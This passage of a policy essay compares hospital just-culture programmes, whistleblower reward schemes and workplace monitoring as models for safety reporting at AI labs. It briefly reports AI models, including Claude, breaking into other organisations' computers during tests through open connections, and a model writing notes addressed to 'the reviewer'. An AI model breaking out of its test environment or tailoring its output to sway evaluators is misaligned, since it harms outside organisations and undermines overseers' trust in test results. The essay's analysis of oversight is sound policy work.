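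A common criticism is that hospitals change their policies while managers carry on as before. Edwards found that managers rate their hospital's response to error about 20% higher than other staff do. Amanda Oates, Mersey Care's personnel director, admits she once had the same blind spot. In MiP's *Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust*, she says that senior people can easily lose touch with what their own procedures do to staff. NHS England (2021) reported that even at her trust, some parts of the organisation had taken up the reforms more than others, and Kaur and colleagues name middle managers as an obstacle.

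Supporters can reply that this is a complaint about bad implementation. AHRQ devoted a seminar, *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results* (2016), to a health system whose just-culture work had raised its survey scores. That is a fair defence of the idea, but it is less reassuring to a lab about to adopt the policy, because the lab has to expect the usual implementation rather than the best.

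Critics also doubt that the rules treat everyone alike. Kaur and colleagues argue that when a policy grades people's guilt, their place in the hierarchy affects whether the outcome seems just. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* adds that professions disagree about what behaviour is acceptable, and that people judge an act more harshly when the harm was severe. A senior surgeon and a junior nurse could therefore be assessed with the same questions and judged differently.

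Ethnicity is a particular concern in England, where the NHS has for years found ethnic-minority staff more likely than white staff to face formal discipline. In NHS England's *Sharing good practice Mersey Care* (2019), Mersey Care offered its programme to the NHS race-equality scheme as an example of good practice. The argument for it is that fewer disciplinary cases leave fewer chances for bias, but the relative gap can widen even as cases fall for both groups. If cases fell from 40 to 4 per 1,000 among white staff and from 60 to 8 among minority staff, minority staff would go from 1.5 times as likely as white staff to face a case to twice as likely. Kaur and colleagues do not break their figures down by ethnicity, so they cannot rule this out.

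The hardest objection comes from patients and their families. A family whose child has died because of a mistake may not accept that the system was at fault and nobody will answer for it. Denmark keeps its complaints system running beside the reporting system, so the family can still start a case. A restorative approach brings the family into the review. According to *Humanizing harm*, this makes a meaningful apology more likely, and there is tentative evidence that harmed patients value choosing how to tell their story. New Zealand has gone furthest in making this approach official. Under its 2023 policy on adverse events, health services are expected to offer a restorative response, according to *Restorative initiatives*.

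Some families, though, want a penalty as well as an apology. Restorative programmes still allow some punishment. Rafferty insists that Mersey Care is not "blame-free", and *The last resort* describes a similar programme in Wales that still refers intentional, malicious or criminal acts for formal investigation. But a family that suspects a cover-up may see a confidential review as part of the cover-up.

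### What a lab could copy

Mersey Care changed its disciplinary practice without waiting for a new law, and a lab could do the same. It could promise not to use a self-report as evidence against the person who made it, hold a first conversation within 72 hours, and tell the rest of the team what had happened before rumours spread. It could also survey staff and managers separately, team by team. Much more positive answers from managers than from staff would show that the policy was mostly not being followed in practice.

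A lab that promises not to punish staff for reporting errors controls more of what might happen to them than a hospital does, because no board licenses AI engineers. A nurse who admits an error has to worry about a licensing board as well as an employer, and RaDonda Vaught lost both her job and her licence. But nobody outside the lab can enforce its promise. Engineers would be relying on a company policy that the next chief executive could drop, whereas the statute that protects Danish nurses binds their employer, the authorities and the courts.

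Confidentiality works less well in a small field. Danish reports reach the national board without names, but they still identify the hospital and the department. Leaving out the name protects a nurse in a department of eighty people. But there are only a few leading AI labs, so a description of an unusual model in an unusual test could tell a well-informed reader which lab the report came from and which five people were present.

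Rivalry between labs is a bigger obstacle to sharing reports. A lab that describes a flaw in its training may reveal how it trains its models, whereas a Copenhagen hospital gives away nothing of value when it tells others to stock one type of infusion pump. An American-style safety organisation could take reports from several labs and keep those reports out of court, but the labs would still have to trust it not to leak secrets to competitors. The labs might begin by reporting faults that reveal little, such as the open connections behind Anthropic's break-ins. Other customers of the same testing partner would have wanted to know about those connections early.

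Copying only the confidential half of the Danish system would be a mistake. Denmark can keep its reports confidential partly because patients usually know they have been in hospital and can complain if something went wrong. At least two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the break-in. People who do not know they have been harmed cannot complain, so a lab that keeps staff reports confidential would also need a duty to tell the victims.

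## Whether rewards bring out reports that trust does not

A promise not to punish honest error gives an engineer some reason to admit a mistake, but it does not make a manager admit to hiding a failed test, and it offers the manager's staff little in return for the risk of exposing it. Two large programmes under American law encourage such reports by paying people who expose fraud, one for fraud against investors and the other for fraud against the government. Both have run long enough for researchers to study how people respond.

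### How the SEC pays

Congress created the SEC's programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the programme pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected if they volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million.

The SEC decides who gets an award and how much. If the largest possible award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC normally pays the full 30%. In bigger cases it considers how important the information was and how much the person helped investigators. It may pay more to people who used their company's internal reporting system, and less to people who took part in the misconduct.

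The SEC can also pay less to people who waited too long. A percentage reward makes waiting attractive, because a fraud that grows will probably bring a larger fine. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Waiting for a bigger fine could do much more damage at an AI lab, where the danger might be a model already in use.

Few tips to the SEC lead to an award. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, though two people sent about 12,000 of them. It made awards to 48 people and turned down 275. That is about one award for every 300 tips, excluding those from the two people, although many of the awards were for tips from earlier years. One whistleblower who won an award had not yet been paid because the SEC had not collected any money in the case.

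The total awarded also varies widely from year to year. It fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. In fiscal 2026 the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, still thinks the agency has become stingier. That complaint is unsurprising, since Smoak writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers. But an employee deciding whether to risk a career would find it hard to plan around totals that vary this much.

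### How the False Claims Act pays

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue, on the government's behalf, people and companies that knowingly cheat the federal government. The Justice Department may take over the case or leave the whistleblower to pursue it alone, so the case can continue even if officials lose interest. A court or a settlement determines what the defendant owes, which can be three times the government's loss plus penalties. The whistleblower typically receives 15–30% of the recovery, and the Act sets no minimum like the SEC's $1 million.

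Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments that year totaled more than $6.8 billion, including $5.3 billion from suits that whistleblowers had filed that year or earlier. More than $5.7 billion of the total involved health care.

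The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that this total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen that was still under appeal, so not all of the money has been collected. Even without that verdict, whistleblowers clearly help the government win large sums. But the totals can't show how many of them would have come forward without a reward.

### More suits, and better ones

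In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, before the SEC's programme existed. Employees had revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. Health-care companies get much of their income from the government, so an employee who exposed fraud there could often claim a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act, while most employees elsewhere could not.

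That is a large difference, though money may not explain all of it. Ordinary staff can probably recognise a false medical bill more easily than a false entry in a company's accounts, and some may feel a duty to patients that they wouldn't feel to shareholders. A reward might have to be large because in 82% of the study's cases with a named employee, that person lost their job, left under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

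*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) makes a closer comparison, using appeals court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act. When the expected gain rose, people filed more suits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlement. This suggests that the money did not mainly attract opportunists, whose suits should have been weaker than usual.

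This is the best evidence that rewards bring out useful reports, but it comes from fraud cases, where investigators can compare an invoice with what a company delivered. Investigators may have much less to check in a dispute over whether a lab understated a model's dangers.

### Conscience, grudges and money

People who accept a reward may still act from conscience. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 drug-industry whistleblowers, all of whom had filed suits that could pay them a share of the proceeds. The motives they gave most often were integrity, justice and altruism. People who have sued for millions have good reason to describe themselves this way, but half of the whistleblowers also reported stress-related health problems, so suing was not an easy way to make money.

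Beri and Baker's own dataset of 30 well-known whistleblowers gives a similar impression. At least eight had some financial motive, although the law rarely offered them a reward. At least ten had a grudge. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, may have acted purely for money, and he did not work for Madoff.

The personal consequences were often severe. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% of the 30 whistleblowers and helped those of 17–30%. At least four received death threats. Only four tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later exposed. That number is probably low because people who stay anonymous are less likely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers like Beri and Baker's. The sample also leans towards the United States, where 73% of the cases took place. Because it leaves out people who kept quiet, it cannot show whether a reward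 would have persuaded them to speak.

### When a reward puts people off

Offering money can also make people less willing to report. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 employees about misconduct they might discover at work. They varied what the law offered or demanded, such as a reward, protection from retaliation or a duty to report. In some cases a reward led to less reporting.

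A likely reason is that payment changes how reporting looks to colleagues and to the person doing it. An employee who would be proud to protect the public by reporting may be ashamed to do it for money. A small reward could be worse than none, because it spoils the moral motive without being large enough to replace it.

Reward programmes may also discourage some reports. The SEC pays nothing in cases below its $1 million threshold. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, 2017) found in an experiment that people who thought a fraud was unlikely to qualify were less willing to report it than if no reward programme had existed. The programme seems to have made them consider whether they would be paid for reporting.

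Suppose a new law paid millions to people who exposed falsified safety tests. An engineer who found an open connection in a test environment would earn nothing for reporting it, and might come to think of it as too small to bother anyone with. The lab could then get more reports of fraud and fewer of near-misses, even if nobody feared their colleagues any more than before.

The experiments and the court study can both be right. Participants in the experiments described or imagined what they would do, with no career at stake, while Dey and colleagues studied real lawsuits involving large sums. A review by Wallmeier (2023), which Beri and Baker cite, also concludes that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but finds conflicting evidence on whether they weaken moral motives.

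### Britain's change of direction

In 2014 Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, advised Parliament against copying the American programmes. Their note, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. It warned that rewards could prompt malicious reports and lead some people to entrap colleagues. It also warned that a witness with money at stake would be less convincing in court, and that companies' internal reporting systems might suffer.

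Dey and colleagues have since supplied some of the evidence that the regulators found missing. The fear of entrapment still looks reasonable, because many players in the cartel experiments joined a cartel only to betray it.

Other British authorities have moved towards rewards. In 2023 the competition authority raised its maximum payment for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. HMRC, the tax authority, went further in November 2025 with a scheme much like the American ones. It offers informants 15–30% of the extra tax collected in cases worth at least £1.5 million. A percentage reward suits tax well because the authority can measure how much money a tip brought in.

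### Three-quarters of which whistleblowers?

Companies have long complained that outside rewards encourage staff to bypass them. If an employee tells a manager about a violation and the company quietly fixes it, there may be no fine for the employee to share. Going straight to the SEC preserves the chance of an award. If staff at an AI lab bypassed their managers, the loss would be serious, because a manager can shut down a faulty test the same afternoon, while a government investigation may take years.

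Supporters of rewards often reply that about three-quarters of the people who win SEC awards had first raised the matter internally. In SEC annual reports, the share ranges from about three-quarters to over four-fifths, depending on the year, but it covers only award winners who were current or former insiders. The share also includes those who hadn't told anyone at the company but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew.

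The first of these details changes the figure a good deal. The SEC's 2024 report, as cited by Beri and Baker, put insiders at 62% of whistleblowers. Three-quarters of 62% is about 47%, so fewer than half of all award winners would have raised the matter internally. That is not what people usually take the claim to mean, though it is no cause for alarm, since an outside investor has no internal channel to use. The SEC's report for fiscal 2025 gives no such figure.

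Even the correct figure could not settle the dispute. Suppose 1,000 employees discover violations in a year. Without rewards, 600 of them tell their employers. With rewards, only 300 do. Employers fix 270 of those 300 problems, and the other 30 employees go to the SEC, as do 10 people who never told their employers. If all 40 win awards, three-quarters of the winners will have reported internally first, even though internal reports have halved. The share could also be three-quarters if internal reports had doubled.

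The SEC's rules also influence who wins awards. The SEC raises awards for people who report internally, and if they send it a tip within 120 days, it treats the tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report. These rules are sensible ways to protect internal reporting, but they also give whistleblowers and their lawyers a reason to describe a worried chat with a supervisor as an internal report.

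A better test would count reports to companies' internal hotlines before and after rewards became available, and compare those counts with counts at companies where staff could not claim a reward. Like hospital incident counts, these would be hard to interpret on their own, because fewer reports could mean less misconduct. The test would therefore also have to check how many of the reports were true.

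Money is only one reason to report outside the company, and most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers did so without using a legal route that could have paid them. The law can also push people to report outside without offering them a reward. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the protections against retaliation in the law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme cover only people who report to the SEC, so an employee who told only their manager did not have them. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) suggests that the ruling partly explains that year's record number of tips.

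### Colleagues as partners

Rewards like the SEC's may do less harm to trust between teammates than fine-insured bounties would. Fines in corporate cases often fall on the company, so someone who reports a fraud is not necessarily taking money from a teammate. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $4.5 million to a group of whistleblowers who must have trusted each other a good deal, since they had worked together to expose their employer's false claims about an investment project.

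Whistleblowers still compete to some extent. When several report the same case, the SEC divides the award according to how much each contributed, and it considers who came forward first. Two engineers who discover a falsified test together would therefore need to decide quickly whether to report it jointly.

### Which AI reports could earn a reward?

Both programmes pay rewards out of penalties, so they can reward a report only if somebody has broken a law and the authorities can prove it. The engineer's open connection probably broke no law, so a report about it would not qualify. A report of a researcher's first unease about Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer" would probably not qualify either, since no law forbids a model from writing odd comments in its code.

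Existing rewards might, however, cover reports that a lab lied about a test, depending on whom it deceived. In Bullock and Arnold's example, a lab misrepresents its cyberattack tests in public. If it told investors the same lies to raise money, the SEC's programme might apply. If it sold the model to a federal agency under a contract that required honest test results, the False Claims Act might apply. The Justice Department already uses the Act against contractors that knowingly break the cybersecurity requirements in their contracts. A lab that deceived only the public might fall outside both, however dangerous its model was.

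A special reward for reporting AI violations would also require large fines. Suppose a researcher expects to lose $3 million in future earnings by exposing a lab, and sees a 30% chance that the report will lead to a fine. If the reward is 20% of the fine, the researcher breaks even only when the fine is $50 million. California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models capped fines at $1 million per violation. Even a 30% share of that would be $300,000, and the fine for a single violation would be too small to qualify for a reward under a threshold like the SEC's.

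Beri and Baker would respond with larger fines and a larger share for the whistleblower. They draw on the economist Givati, who finds that the best reward rises with what a company gains from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower stands to lose. Both are unusually high in AI. But they recommend introducing the scheme gradually, because companies could use a very generous one as an excuse to resist audits.

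False accusations are a greater danger in AI than in tax. Givati argues that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If innocent companies were fined almost as often as guilty ones, they would have less reason to obey the law. An official judging whether a lab sincerely thought a model was safe would make more mistakes than a tax inspector, who can usually work out what somebody owed. Labs would learn from each wrongful fine that candid internal debate creates evidence against them.

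### Rewards for exposing chip smugglers

The AI-related reward proposal that has advanced furthest in Congress concerns chips rather than near-misses. American law restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get round the rules. Lawfare describes a huge breach that officials missed. TechInsights, an independent research firm, discovered that a chip sold by the Chinese company Huawei appeared to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC then reported the violation to the American authorities, but millions of chips had already reached China.

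The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected from people who break the export rules. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), its designers modelled it on the SEC's programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the rules, would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. These requirements would address a common reason people stayed silent in Beri and Baker's cases, which was that they expected nobody to act.

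The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026. A House version cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee by 43 votes to 1 on April 22. It would apply to cases worth more than $1 million, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026). FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the committee vote as the latest House action and does not show that the bill has become law.

Rewards suit chip smuggling for the same reasons they suit tax evasion. The rule is fairly clear, the chips are physical objects, and a warehouse worker or accountant may hold shipping records that prove who knew what. That proof is especially valuable because, according to Lawfare, the Bureau is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without it. A different bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, covers reports about how labs test their models. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower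 Protection Right on Its First Try* calls it Congress's first serious attempt at AI-specific safeguards for whistleblowers. The bill offers them protection rather than a share of any fine.

### Paying for reports inside the company

An organisation can reward its own staff for reports, and the money need not come from a fine. In April 2026 the SEC Office of Inspector General (2026) announced cash awards for SEC employees who report fraud, waste or mismanagement within the agency, if their reports lead to significant, verifiable savings. Mismanagement need not be illegal, so this scheme could pay for reports of some problems that the SEC's larger programme would not cover.

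A lab could adapt the idea by paying staff who report near-misses, including their own. Near-misses rarely produce verifiable savings, because nobody knows how much the lab would have lost if a model had used an open connection. The lab would have to pay a fixed sum or judge how useful each report was. A large fixed sum might tempt someone to leave a connection open in order to report it, while a small one could have the effect that Feldman and Lobel warn about. Paying the whole team when one member reports might avoid some of this, since colleagues would then gain when someone admits a mistake instead of when they accuse someone. A lab could try it on a few teams first and check their reports against its test records.

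## Whether surveillance can replace voluntary reporting

Leniency and rewards both work only if somebody decides to report a problem. An employer can find problems without such reports by recording what staff and machines do and searching the records, which is how Anthropic found its break-ins. If these searches catch most problems, it matters less whether engineers trust the people around them.

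### How much harm staff never report

Hospitals provide the best argument for monitoring, because researchers can compare what staff reported with what patients' records show. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues reviewed the records of 795 adults chosen at random from patients at three large American hospitals in October 2004. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes. Trained reviewers searched each record for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote, and investigated any they found. A physician had to approve their conclusions.

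The record review found 354 adverse events. Software that screened the hospitals' discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded 4. At one hospital, a separate team checked the results against everything else in the patients' files. The record review had identified 95% of the patients who suffered an adverse event, and voluntary reports had identified none.

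Staff were probably less secretive than these numbers suggest. Classen and colleagues counted any physical injury from medical care that needed extra treatment or monitoring, whether or not it was preventable. A nurse may see no reason to report an infection that surgeons warn every patient about. In a later study of a Texas health system, voluntary reports and discharge-code screening would similarly have revealed less than 5% of the adverse events that reviewers found (AHRQ PSNet, 2014).

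*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, used a national sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers had gone through the patients' records, and physicians had identified 302 cases of harm. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained each case and, if not, why staff hadn't reported it. Hospitals said whether staff had reported the harm in 293 cases. Staff had reported 40 of these (14%), including only 2 of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability.

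According to hospital administrators, staff probably did not consider 62% of the events reportable, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or the harm was an expected side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually report. The administrators suspected that staff had not reported these because they were short of time or assumed a colleague would do it. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters.

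That list doesn't include fear, though fear may have played a part, since frightened staff are unlikely to explain themselves to an administrator. But even if staff had reported every event of the kinds they normally report, the reporting rate would have reached only 38%. To raise it further, hospitals would have had to make clearer what counts as harm, which neither a bounty nor a kinder manager would do. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators the inspectors interviewed kept a list of events that staff must report. A lab could write such a list in an afternoon and put unplanned internet access first.

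The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 events, hospitals had missed 49% and captured 35%, and the inspectors could not determine whether the other 16% had been captured. The 35% is not comparable with the earlier 14% as a measure of staff openness, because it includes harm that hospitals found through their own surveillance. Reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events.

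Hospitals already rely heavily on monitoring but still miss about half the harm. Of the 48 captured events with enough information to judge, they had investigated only 17, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements.

The administrators in the 2012 study knew their reporting systems were incomplete but still valued them, mainly because a person who was there can describe the circumstances and possible causes in a way that other methods can't. Reports can also cover near-misses, which record review mostly can't. For example, if a nurse picks up the wrong vial, notices and puts it back, nothing appears in the patient's chart. Computers, however, can log a dangerous setting even when it causes no harm.

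### Badges that count hand-washing

Monitoring can change behaviour as well as detect it. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) studied hospital badges that recorded when each caregiver used a hand-sanitiser dispenser. Their data covered 71 units at 42 hospitals over more than three years, and over 20 million occasions when somebody should have cleaned their hands. The units started monitoring at different times, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends.

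UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that hand hygiene improved a great deal among workers with badges, and kept improving until the twentieth month of monitoring. It then slipped, and after three years it was back to its first-month level, which was still well above the level before monitoring began. Workers without badges showed no change.

Nine hospital units eventually stopped using badges to monitor individuals, and hand hygiene there fell below its level before the badges were introduced. Dai suggests in *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, from Washington University in St. Louis, that fear of penalties may have displaced caregivers' own motivation, leaving neither once monitoring ended, but adds that this explanation cannot be tested with the data. Nine units is also a small sample, and hospitals may have dropped the badges in places where other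 things were going wrong.

Monitoring helped most in units where staff already had good habits. Likewise, a lab team that checks its network settings carefully might benefit most from software that double-checks them. If the lab later dropped the software, the team might have lost the habit of checking the settings themselves.

These results support using surveillance to get people to perform a simple act that a machine can count. Raising a doubt about a safety test is different, because nobody can say in advance how many doubts a researcher should have.

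### When watching backfires

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies with less encouraging results. In a survey of more than 100 American employees, those who were monitored were more likely to ignore instructions, take unapproved breaks and steal office equipment. This could be because employers monitor the people they already distrust. To test whether monitoring itself was the cause, the researchers gave another 200 employees a set of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. All of them then had a chance to cheat, and those who had been told about the surveillance cheated more.

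Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for their own actions. The effect shrank when the administrator treated them respectfully and paid them the promised reward. The researchers also acknowledge earlier studies in which monitoring deterred a particular offence, such as theft by restaurant workers.

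A weaker sense of responsibility could also reduce reporting of near-misses. An engineer who knows that software inspects every connection may rely on it to catch problems, much as hospital staff assumed that a colleague would file the report.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and found that the average effects of monitoring were small.

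| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | -0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | -0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting resources or humiliating coworkers | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for little more than 1% of the differences in stress. On these figures, monitoring does not, on average, badly harm a workplace or raise output. The averages may understate the harm, because Siegel and colleagues suspect that laboratory experiments produce weaker effects than real jobs. In one such experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Many of the field studies took place in call centres, where the work is far more standardised than research.

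The averages also combine kinds of monitoring that have different effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers had more positive attitudes where organisations monitored more openly and less invasively. That fits Thiel and colleagues' result on fair treatment. But neither Thiel's team nor Siegel's measured whether monitored staff admit fewer errors, so it is a guess to infer from the findings on stress and cheating that monitored staff would also report fewer safety problems.

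### Flight recorders and gatekeepers

Airlines have long combined constant recording with voluntary reports. In flight-data monitoring, equipment on the aircraft logs its speed, height, engine settings and other data throughout every flight. Software later flags moments when the aircraft went outside set limits, for example by approaching a runway too fast. Analysts look for patterns in these events without seeing the crews' names. If many crews arrive too high at the same airport, the arrival procedure is a more likely cause than the pilots.

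Flight data often doesn't show why a particular event happened. A crew may have come in fast because they misjudged the approach, or because a controller kept them high until late. At U.S. airlines, only a "gatekeeper", usually a representative of the pilots' union, can look up who was flying. The gatekeeper contacts the crew, asks what happened, and passes the explanation to the analysts without the names.

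Pilots accept this partly because they trust the gatekeeper, who answers to their union as well as to the programme. A 2001 rule also gives them some protection from punishment. Under it, the FAA does not use data from an approved programme in enforcement cases against an airline or its staff, except over criminal or deliberate acts. This complements the protection pilots get when they report to NASA. International standards from ICAO require airlines to run such programmes on large aircraft and to keep them non-punitive.

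The recordings also cover the aircraft rather than what pilots say to each other. Pilots' unions have been much more protective of cockpit voice recordings and have fought to restrict their use to accident investigations. Pilots have an obvious interest in the results too, since they are on the aircraft themselves.

No experiment has tested which of these features matters most by removing them one at a time. The best evidence that the gatekeeper matters is that pilots who had avoided the FAA's own reporting programme were willing to report to NASA.

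Airlines that monitor flight data still need crews to report. Two pilots may mishear an instruction and correct themselves before the aircraft leaves its path. The flight data would look normal, but the next crew might make the same mistake and not catch it. British Airways ran flight-data monitoring alongside its reporting scheme.

### What a lab's logs leave out

Suppose the engineer's lab logs every change to its test environments. The records would show who switched on internet access, when, and whether the model used it. A program could check for open connections every few minutes and close them. The engineer would not need to report the mistake, and the lab would learn of it even if the engineer never noticed. Software is probably better than any reporting scheme for this kind of near-miss.

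The log would not show why the engineer made the mistake. Perhaps the instructions were unclear, or the engineer copied a faulty template that six other teams also use. Someone has to ask, and the engineer will answer more freely if the answer can't end up in a performance review. A lab could have a gatekeeper handle this conversation, as airlines do. But most lab staff have no union to provide one, so they might have to elect a colleague or agree on an outsider.

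Someone also has to look at the logs. Anthropic's held evidence of the break-ins for months before anyone searched them.

The larger gap in surveillance is that it doesn't record doubts. If a researcher suspects that a model passed a test only because the test was too easy, the log shows the pass but not the suspicion. Anyone could read Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer", but they became an alignment concern only when a person found them strange.

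Monitoring could help a lab overall while making this gap worse. Suppose 100 safety problems arise in a year. Logs contain clear signs of 60, and the only sign of the other 40 is that someone has doubts. Staff report 30% of the problems they could report. Monitoring catches 90% of the 60, and staff report some of the rest.

| | Problems visible in logs (60) | Unwritten doubts (40) | Total found |
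|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Monitoring, with staff as willing to report as before | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Monitoring, with staff half as willing | 55 | 6 | 61 |

In the last row, the lab finds twice as many problems as it did with reports alone, so managers would naturally call the monitoring a success. They would not see the six doubts that nobody raised. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how serious those doubts were compared with the 37 extra faults found in the logs.

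### Reading the staff's messages

A lab could try to find staff's doubts by encouraging people to write them down, or by searching what they already write to each other. Language models make the search easy because they can read every message in a company, but using them fairly is harder.

Suppose 1,000 employees each write 50 messages a day, and one message in 100,000 shows somebody hiding a danger. A monitoring model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand. It would find a real case about every two days and flag about 50 innocent messages a day, or roughly 110 for each real case it finds. Many of those would probably be candid doubts, since a message like "I'm not sure this test means anything" looks a lot like the beginning of a cover-up. Checking network settings avoids this problem because a connection is either open or closed.

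Labs also have reasons unrelated to safety reports for watching staff. Competitors and foreign governments would like their secrets, and the espionage arrest at OpenAI gives other labs reason to take the threat seriously. An investigator tracing a leak might start with the list of people who opened a document, then use a model to compare the leaked text with what those people wrote. The list reveals little about anyone's opinions, but the comparison exposes private conversations to the employer, including any in which staff discussed whether the company was being careless.

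A lab could limit the damage by letting investigators read messages only after access records had narrowed the search to a few people, and only with the approval of someone outside management. It could also promise not to hold any safety concerns the investigators found against the people who raised them. Staff would have to trust the lab to keep that promise.

### Meta's recording programme

Meta, which builds AI models, is a large-scale example of how staff react to being recorded. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative, which would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI agents to use computers. Meta said that the data was "not used for any other purpose", according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). The programme also captured what was on employees' screens, according to *'Watching Really Smart People'*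 (International Business Times UK, 2026).

More than 1,500 people signed a petition against Meta's employee-tracking programme. By early June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later that month it paused the whole programme because sensitive data had been left visible inside the company (Washenko, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, 2026; Stan, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, 2026). The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

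Meta was not trying to catch anyone, so we can't tell from this episode whether monitoring uncovers hidden dangers. But the episode does show that telling staff why their data is collected gives them limited protection. Meta could have used the data only as it said it would and still exposed an employee's private complaint to the people it was about. Airlines reduce this risk by collecting less sensitive data and letting very few people connect it to a name.

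There is no public evidence that Meta's staff reported fewer safety problems while the programme ran. An employee who wanted to share a doubt privately could have used the 30-minute pause or spoken to a colleague in person.

### Does monitoring spare colleagues or silence them?

Supporters of monitoring can fairly claim that it spares colleagues from having to inform on each other. If software finds the open connection, no teammate has to choose between loyalty and a bounty, and nobody has to wonder who talked. The hospital studies partly support this claim, since reviewers found hundreds of injuries without asking nurses to accuse each other. Airlines show that a workforce can tolerate constant recording for years. None of these studies measured whether monitoring makes colleagues trust each other more.

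The claim also applies only to problems that leave a record. If a manager tells the team in a meeting to omit a failed test from the safety documents, there may be no record of the instruction, and exposing the manager still takes a colleague who is willing to talk.

Opponents reply that people who feel watched move their candid conversations out of writing. The monitoring studies support this only indirectly, through small increases in stress and rule-breaking. A 2024 court case offers closer evidence. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, found that the company had trained its employees to avoid creating damaging evidence. Staff had also used chats that were automatically deleted after a day. The case shows that thousands of skilled people can learn to write as if a hostile reader will see their words. It doesn't prove that monitoring has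 the same effect, because Google's staff were guarding against courts and regulators rather than their own managers, and the company encouraged them.

If lab staff learned the same habit of raising concerns in person instead of in writing, supporters of suspicion would also lose evidence of what managers knew. An engineer who warns a manager by chat leaves a record, but if the engineer gives the warning in a corridor, the manager can later deny having heard it.

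## What happened to safety reports and reporters inside AI labs

Google's staff learned to keep damaging words out of writing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether staff at AI labs have done the same. But in 2026, models from several labs broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The investigations, leaks and dismissals that followed revealed much about who had known what, which helps show whether honest error or concealment caused most of the trouble.

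### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

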